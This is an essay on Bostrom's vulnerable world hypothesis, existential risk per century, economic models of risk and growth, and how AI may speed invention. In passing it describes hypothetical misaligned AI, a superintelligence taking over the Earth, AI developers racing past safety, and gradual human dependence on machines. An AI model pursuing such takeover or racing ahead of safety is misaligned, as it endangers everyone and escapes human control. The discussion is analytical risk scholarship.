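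Bostrom's main thought experiment is called "easy nukes". In September 1933 Leó Szilárd read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

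Szilárd would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to close every physics department, the dismissed students would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered it too. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, and enforced the ban with informers, police raids and executions.

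In the optimistic version of this scenario, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass. In the other version, societies fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. Nobody in 1933 knew enough physics to rule out nuclear weapons this easy to make.

Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Humanity could survive such an event, so the hypothesis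 can be true even if no invention ever causes extinction.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

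Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology that they wrongly think is worth the risk | A physics experiment turns the Earth into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
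| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | Submarines are easy to find, so whoever launches nuclear missiles first is safe from retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people have reasons to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15–20°C instead of about 3°C |

A technology that is harder to use can still count as Type 1 if each use does more damage. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Terrorists would destroy some cities, but most cities might survive. If the same work could instead produce a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

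The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the air shows how Types 0 and 2a can look alike. Suppose the physicists had found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Hitler would get one first. If the air had then ignited, Bostrom would count the disaster as Type 2a, because rivalry pushed people into a risk they would have avoided if they could have trusted one another to wait. In a Type 0 disaster, people go ahead because they have misjudged the danger, and they would do so even if they all cooperated.

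### What colour AI is

AI could create any of these vulnerabilities. Developers might all agree that a system is safe and be wrong, which would be Type 0. A published model that a beginner could use to make a deadly virus would be Type 1. Bostrom says the race to build superintelligence could be Type 2a, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

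Joy quotes a passage that fits Type 2b, written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument. The passage describes people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is so dependent that "turning them off would amount to suicide". People give up power gradually in this story, without anyone seizing it. A company that delegates one more task to an AI agent saves money and barely adds to society's overall dependence. Bostrom suspects that a personal gain of less than 1% of annual income would tempt at least half the world's people to do something slightly harmful of this kind.

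AI looks like a grey ball so far, but the colour of a ball may depend on what people do after drawing it. Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as grey too, yet he cites a 2013 estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. If that estimate is right, nuclear weapons were more likely than not to cause a nuclear war, and they count as grey only because it didn't happen. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low.

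AI also speeds up the invention of other technologies. Microscopes and computers did this too, but people still had to choose every experiment and interpret the results. If AI takes over more of that work, inventions that would have taken a century might arrive in a decade or two, while parliaments and treaty negotiations might move no faster than they do now. AI could then lead to devastation even if it always did what people asked, by helping them discover something they couldn't control.

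Von Neumann's argument assumed that human reaction times set the pace of technological change. AI agents that do research without waiting for people would weaken that assumption. A new technology could then affect the whole world too suddenly for people to adapt.

### Putting numbers on the urn

The danger from faster invention depends on how many black balls are left. One way to estimate the risk is Laplace's rule, which gives probabilities for events that have never happened. After n harmless draws, the chance that the next is harmless is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the chance for the one after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that the next m draws are all harmless, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one black ball is m/(n + m + 1).

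After 1,000 harmless draws, the chance of a black ball in the next 100 is 100/1,101, or 9.1%. If AI let people make 1,000 inventions in the time 100 would otherwise take, the chance over that period would be about 50%.

Nobody knows how many draws humanity has made. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the rule to four ways of counting them.

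| What counts as one draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

The size of the unit hardly matters. If we counted every $1 million of output as a draw, both totals would be 1,000 times as large and the answer would still be 90%. The answers differ because each way of counting implies a different ratio of future to past invention. If most invention is still to come, a clean record so far covers only a small part of the total.

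Laplace's rule also implies that we are certain to draw a black ball eventually, because it assigns zero probability to an urn without any. A reader of the essay objected to this, and allowing for that possibility greatly lowers the risk. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that there are no black balls and otherwise keep Laplace's assumptions. An urn with no black balls always produces 1,000 harmless draws, while under Laplace's assumptions the chance of such a run is only 1 in 1,001. After 1,000 harmless draws, we would therefore be 99.9% sure that there were no black balls, and the chance of drawing one in the next 100 draws would fall from 9.1% to about 1 in 11,000.

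We shouldn't trust that figure either. If one ball in 10,000 were black, we would still have about a 90% chance of drawing 1,000 balls without hitting one, so we can hardly tell from our record whether the urn has that many black balls or none. Yet the next 100 draws would carry about a 1% risk of a black ball. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) argues that, if Bostrom's hypothesis is right, we need to assess the catastrophic risk from invention. Counting harmless inventions can't help much with that, because the result depends mostly on our starting assumptions.

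### Some candidates

Studying particular technologies is more informative. Molecular manufacturing would build objects molecule by molecule, with atomic precision. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world, which he called "grey goo". The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley later argued that such machines could not work, partly because their tools would be too large and too sticky to place single atoms.

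Drexler still thought molecular manufacturing was possible. But in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that it would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that its use in weapons was a greater worry than an accident. That year, Britain's Royal Society reported that it had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such self-copying machines were possible. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey, however, thought weapons made with molecular nanotechnology were as likely as superintelligent AI to cause extinction. Most of them were not specialists in nanotechnology, though, and the technology is still hypothetical.

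In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a country able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. NASA demonstrated a first step towards deflecting asteroids in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit around a larger one. But an asteroid would make a poor weapon, because suitable ones seldom pass nearby, moving one would probably take years, and astronomers elsewhere could see it coming. A government able to do this would find nuclear missiles far easier to use. Military specialists worry more about attacks on satellites, which could do great economic damage but would be unlikely to kill a billion people.

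Physicists have investigated several ways a particle collider might destroy the Earth. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* lists three that came up before an American collider began operating in 2000. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a "strangelet", a lump of matter that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. A collision might also shift empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and possibly destroy the observable universe.

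Almost all physicists consider these risks negligible, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. The dispute is mostly about how to quantify the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that one group of physicists removed the reassuring descriptions of its risk limits from its report and no longer tried to say what level of risk would be acceptable. An acceptable level is hard to set because even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to about eight expected deaths.

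The calculation itself may also be wrong, as it was for the Castle Bravo bomb. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the Large Hadron Collider to show that this problem is serious when the calculated risk is tiny, because the chance of a flaw in the argument can be far larger than that risk. Nobody should therefore take a figure such as "one in a billion" literally, though this doesn't make colliders dangerous.

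Other candidates are closer to existing weapons. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. That would bring the world slightly closer to easy nukes, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for it. He also suggests that swarms of killer drones might give an advantage to whoever attacks first. Many biologists take the danger of mirror bacteria seriously enough that they have agreed not to make them.

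Specialists worry most about possible technologies that resemble existing ones. They may be right to, but the resemblance also makes the dangers easier to imagine. In 1955, von Neumann discussed climate control and free energy at length but did not mention genetic engineering. Although he was a pioneer of computing, he expected computers to be used mainly for calculation, planning and industrial control.

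### Is the urn a fair picture?

In the simplest version of the urn, each draw is random and has no effect on the next. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that this leaves no room for technology to reduce later risks, though Bostrom thinks the world could escape its vulnerability. Real inventions do affect how dangerous later ones are. A biological weapon that would have been devastating in 1900 might do much less harm in a country with modern vaccines, so medical progress has made some of the technologies still in the urn less dangerous.

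Bostrom accepts that his comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn is too simple. He suggests that there may be clues to whether a technology is dangerous before it is invented, and that developing one technology can lead to others. Researchers could then try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Mirror bacteria show that people can sometimes recognise a dangerous technology before they develop it.

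Defences help only if they exist and arrive in time. Suppose ten dangerous technologies lie ahead and each has a defence. If each defence is equally likely to come before or after the danger, the chance that all ten come first is less than 1 in 1,000. Even if each has a 99% chance of coming first, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one comes too late. If a defence is late, people may get through a short gap by luck. But the gap can be long, and after eight decades of nuclear weapons there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

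Another objection is that nobody can say what counts as one technology. AI could be one ball, or each new model could be a separate one. This is a serious problem for the calculations with Laplace's rule, as the range from 1% to 90% shows. It only slightly weakens the hypothesis itself, which refers to a set of capabilities that people will reach at some point and doesn't require counting inventions.

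Bostrom counts ideologies and ways of organising institutions as technologies, so the urn also contains new forms of government. This creates a different difficulty, because a system built to protect the world from black balls could itself be a black ball.

### Is the protection worse than the danger?

Bostrom rejects giving up technology altogether as a solution, because he thinks it is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also doesn't expect much from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

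An example shows why the reduction is so small. Suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation is between one and 10,000, with each of the four tenfold ranges equally likely and the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If 10,000 people are willing to attack, devastation is certain. If 5,000 are, the chance is still 92.5%, because on that scale halving the number removes less than a third of one tenfold range.

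This leaves better policing and stronger global government. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behavior. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

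Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes. If one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction, there are about 8,200 such people in the world. A system that wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000 would accuse about 820,000, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept jailing people at that ratio after losing a few great cities. If the system also missed one plotter in 1,000, about eight would get through. Civilisation could survive if each of them destroyed a city, but perhaps not if one of them released a pathogen that could kill billions.

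Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could shield a despot from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He also warns that a world government taken over by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

Such a regime could be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overthrow it. Suppose surveillance would remove a 10% chance of devastation, and that civilisation would fail to recover from one in 20 such disasters. Surveillance would then remove an existential risk of 0.5%. If it had more than a 0.5% chance of leading to permanent tyranny, it would raise the total existential risk, though it might still save many lives.

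Bostrom argues that if we wait for a black ball to appear before accepting the danger of a surveillance system, it might be too late to build one. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone could use it to kill millions, while the system would take years to build. Governments are also slow to act on dangers they can see. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that their arsenals could destroy them, and the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons instead of agreeing to get rid of them. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and using it fully only in an emergency, though he admits that its existence would tempt future rulers.

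In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one participant replied that surveillance would not be necessary even if somebody could start a pandemic that would kill billions. They argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment might stop it, and that governments like those we know would be unlikely to use surveillance well or give it up afterwards. This is a good answer for diseases that such defences could stop, but it would not help against nuclear weapons that were easy to make, because nothing comparable protects a city from a bomb.

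Watching individuals would also do little to stop governments or companies from racing to build superintelligence, since those who run the surveillance might be the ones racing. Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could even make wars between states worse. For Type 2a, he wants global institutions able to settle the most dangerous disputes, and he notes that one dominant superpower could in theory settle them instead. Rival countries would have good reason to fear that, and might race harder to prevent it.

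He suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could check the people who work in certain biology laboratories, let only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, and pay for better detection of outbreaks. These measures would restrict freedom far less than making everyone wear a camera around their neck, but they protect only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

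## Whether the danger per century will rise, fall or end

An estimate for one century is a poor guide to how long humanity will last, because humanity has to survive every later century too. If r₁ is the risk of an existential catastrophe in the first century, r₂ in the second, and so on, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r₁₀). Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. If the risk halved every century, the chance would be about 70%, and barely lower however many centuries followed.

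| Risk per century, starting at one in six | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth of its value each century | 4% | 0% |
| Stays the same | 16% | 1 in 83 million |
| Falls slowly (1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on) | 33% | 5% |
| Stays at one in six for two centuries, then drops to 1 in 1,000 | 69% | 63% |
| Halves each century | 70% | 70% |

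A falling risk may not be enough for humanity to last indefinitely. If the risk falls slowly, as in the table, the chance of surviving n centuries is 5/(n + 5), which shrinks towards zero. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total, as they do when the risk halves each century (1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + … = 1/3). A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per century also reduces the chance of survival towards zero, but it takes about 700 centuries to halve it.

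### The time of perils

On the "time of perils" view, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some would agree on limits and survive, while the others would perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous, and Ord takes a similar view.

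The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, calculates how the benefit of reducing extinction risk depends on the length of the dangerous period. If the risk is the same in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds only a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future. The gain is the same whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century, because a lower risk leaves less danger to remove but a longer future to save, and the two effects cancel. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the same cut adds 16 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts for 50 centuries, the cut again adds only about a tenth of a century, since humanity would almost certainly die out before the risk dropped.

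Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. People think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and future technologies will probably be even more powerful. Anyone who expects safety therefore has to explain what will bring it about.

### Wisdom and other planets

Sagan thought that people had become powerful without becoming wise enough to handle their power. Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people has too little reason to protect the other 95%. A world government would care about everyone, but it would value preventing a catastrophe at most 20 times as much as that country would. Thorstad thinks the pessimists need a much larger change. He also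 expects voters to reject any government far more patient than they are.

An institution can reduce a danger by much more than it increases people's concern. The Montreal Protocol, for example, protected the ozone layer without making people noticeably wiser. But it dealt with a single danger, and a lasting fall in existential risk would require similar success against every new danger.

Sagan also thought that a civilisation would have to spread to other planets to survive. Suppose humanity had ten self-sufficient settlements, each with an independent one-in-six chance of dying out in a given century. The chance of losing all ten in that century would be about 1 in 60 million. But if there were also a 10% chance of a disaster that destroyed every settlement, the total risk would be at least 10%.

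Thorstad argues that the greatest dangers would threaten space settlements as well as Earth. Settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars probably could not stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, which is too late to end a short time of perils.

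*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that some settlements would cut themselves off from everyone else. Misaligned AI or a dangerous ideology would have difficulty reaching them by radio, and an attacker would have to cross a huge distance. Only a few would need to survive for humanity to have a long future. A reader objected that even a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and that settlements would be more fragile than the Earth. The objection seems right for a hostile superintelligence. Isolation would be a better defence against an engineered disease, as long as the settlement could make everything it needed.

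### Could AI end the danger?

A superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent other disasters, including those caused by later AI systems. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies such risks, thinks existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, according to EA Forum's *Time of perils*. Thorstad leaves the possibility of such a superintelligence out of his paper because it raises too many separate questions about AI. He has argued elsewhere against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to superintelligence, including in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

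David Bernard set out what such a rescue would require in Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*. He lists 18 premises that may be needed to show that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable. Five of them concern whether aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend, would bring lasting safety:

- It can solve the other existential risks.
- It can stop misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
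- People with bad aims never gain control of it.
- No unknown danger overwhelms it.

Bernard doubts each of these to some degree. Preventing wars between great powers might be harder for AI than predicting a volcanic eruption, and AI might start new arms races. Stopping every later developer of misaligned AI might require people to give up freedoms they value.

If the five premises are independent and each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 24%. It rises to 59% if each premise has a 90% chance, and falls to 3% if each has a 50% chance. These numbers are probably too pessimistic, because an AI system able to deal with the other risks would also be better at stopping a rival. They also assume that people have already built an aligned superintelligence, which may be the hardest part.

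Even a small chance of lasting safety can greatly improve humanity's odds of long-term survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure that survival. Suppose there is a 10% chance that existential risk disappears after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at one in six per century for ever. Humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries is then about 8%, compared with 1 in 83 million if the risk is certain to stay the same. Nearly all of the 8% comes from the possibility that the risk disappears, so the result depends on the 10% figure, which the essay describes as a subjective judgement.

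The essay also argues that people face the risk of nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist, but may face most of the risk from superintelligence only once, when they build it. If so, it would be a mistake to apply this century's AI risk to every later century. The mistake would be smaller if new and differently trained systems kept arriving, since each might bring a risk of its own.

### Why richer societies may become safer

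Economists have proposed a way for risk to fall without a superintelligence or a general rise in wisdom. Air pollution often rises as a country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk might follow the same path. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which he wrote with Philip Trammell, develops a new version of the argument. It begins with a world where the risk each year depends only on the level of technology.

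In that world, faster progress can be safer because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.1% risk per year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 4.9%. Stopping at that stage would be the worst choice in the long run, since the chance of surviving there is 37% for 1,000 years and less than 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 years.

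This helps only if there is a safer stage to reach. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growing wealth could create one. Let A be the most that a society could consume with its technology, and x the share that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, through spending or by banning risky products. The yearly risk is

kAᵅxᵝ,

where k is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly the risk responds to restraint. In their numerical example α is 1 and β is 2, so the risk is kAx². If technology doubles and people consume everything, both consumption and risk double. If they keep consumption at its old level by halving x, the risk is k × 2A × (x/2)², which is half what it was.

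Poor societies have good reason to choose the extra consumption, since it may mean having enough food or being able to see a doctor. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them, and they have more to lose if everyone dies. The best policy in the model is therefore to accept rising risks at first and later spend a growing share of income on safety.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the benefit of another dollar. The risk then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, as in 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on. This is so slow that a catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero. If γ is above 1, the risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely.

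The example uses a γ of 1.5, a typical estimate in economics. It begins in 1949 and puts today's risk at about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about a century after the start and in the long run halves roughly every 170 years. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, and a sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the numbers partly to make the pattern easy to see, so the 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

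### Where the growth model fails

The model requires β to be greater than α. If restraint reduces the risk by less than new technology raises it, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing. Thorstad points out that safety work, such as asteroid deflection, can itself be dangerous. He also objected that Aschenbrenner's early version treated consumption as the source of the risk, whereas people worried about AI and engineered diseases mainly fear technology. The 2024 version partly answers this objection by making technology itself raise the risk.

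The model also assumes that a government chooses the best policy for everyone. Actual governments suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so each has a reason to leave safety to the others. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early version, a commenter argued that fear of conquest may lead countries to build dangerous weapons, however rich they are. A society that spends more on everything as it gets richer may also spend more on an arms race.

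Competition between companies can have the same effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. If the market is large enough, the companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. More wealth would not necessarily slow such a race, since it could also make the market larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another possible failure, in which people hand economic decisions to an AI system whose goals they fixed before anyone understood the danger from growth. The system might then underestimate the risk and do too little to reduce it.

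Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then reduce humanity's chance of lasting survival to zero. Their argument for growth is therefore strongest when defences and dangers speed up together. It doesn't justify speeding up dangerous technologies alone or removing the rules on their use.

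Their result is also less certain when the risk comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. Suppose humanity must run 100 experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 9.5% whether they take ten years or a hundred. Faster progress is more dangerous if running many experiments at once makes each one riskier, but it may be safer if one safety measure can cover many experiments. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero, because some risky technologies already exist.

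### The last invention

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

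Invention would continue, however, with machines drawing from Bostrom's urn, perhaps much faster than people did. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, the amount of mental work AI can do is growing more than twentyfold each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's progress in a decade is likely even if AI never improves itself and the computing power behind it stops growing, as long as AI can do a substantial part of human researchers' work (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). The new inventions could include weapons of mass destruction.

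A decade like this would make "risk per century" a misleading unit. If danger comes from each new invention, a one-in-six risk that would have been spread over a century would be packed into ten years, and the average yearly risk would rise from 0.18% to 1.8%. But the danger from weapons that already exist depends on how much time passes. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% per year, people would face a 10% risk over those ten years, compared with 63% if the same progress took a century. If the new technology then made nuclear war much less likely, faster progress could save lives.

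Some defences also take time that faster research can't shorten. Suppose that scientists would normally recognise a danger ten years before anyone could use it, and that building a defence takes five years, so the defence is ready five years early. If research goes ten times as fast but the defence still takes five years, the warning lasts one year and the defence arrives four years late. Vaccine trials, treaties and new laws could all cause such a delay, even if AI designed the vaccine or drafted the treaty in an afternoon.

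A delay in AI development helps most if developers use it to build defences. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the risk of operating an existing AI model from the risk of advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down alone adds months of risk from existing models without making the next advance safer. Gan proposes that a company first spend all its computing power on safety research and then follow its original development plan. In his scenario, that plan uses half the company's computing power. Because computing power grows fourfold in a year, the same plan started a year late would use only an eighth, and the company could spend much of the rest on more safety research.

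With a development period of 18 months and a delay of up to a year, this kind of plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for Gan's plan to work. But the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the research were much less productive than Gan assumes, a delay of a year would be too short.

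### Fast proofs and slow weapons

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can speed up discovery. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported that month. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reported that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It implies that no manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute certain quantities.

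Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no materials and a computer can check a formal proof. An AI system can try thousands of arguments and discard those that fail, without waiting for anything to grow or for anyone to build a factory. Most weapons, by contrast, require physical work. The Los Alamos laboratory accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium accounted for more than 80%. If AI had done all of the laboratory's work for free, the project would still have needed those plants.

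Biology falls somewhere in between. In September 2026 Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in 21 hours of searching DNA databases. The system resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have adapted to edit genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system did, and finding out would take laboratory work. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it did not train Claude on users' conversations. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is weaker evidence of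 what AI can do alone, but it still shows how quickly agents can search existing data.

Physical limits may loosen if robots can build and run laboratories and factories, a possibility that MacAskill and Moorhouse call an "industrial explosion". Until then, research on a new bomb or virus will probably speed up much less than mathematics has. Research on cyberattacks is more like mathematics, because an AI system can test an attack immediately on a copy of the target's software. A mathematical discovery could itself be a weapon if it broke a widely used form of encryption. Defenders could use AI to write a replacement just as quickly, but they would still have to install it on millions of machines.
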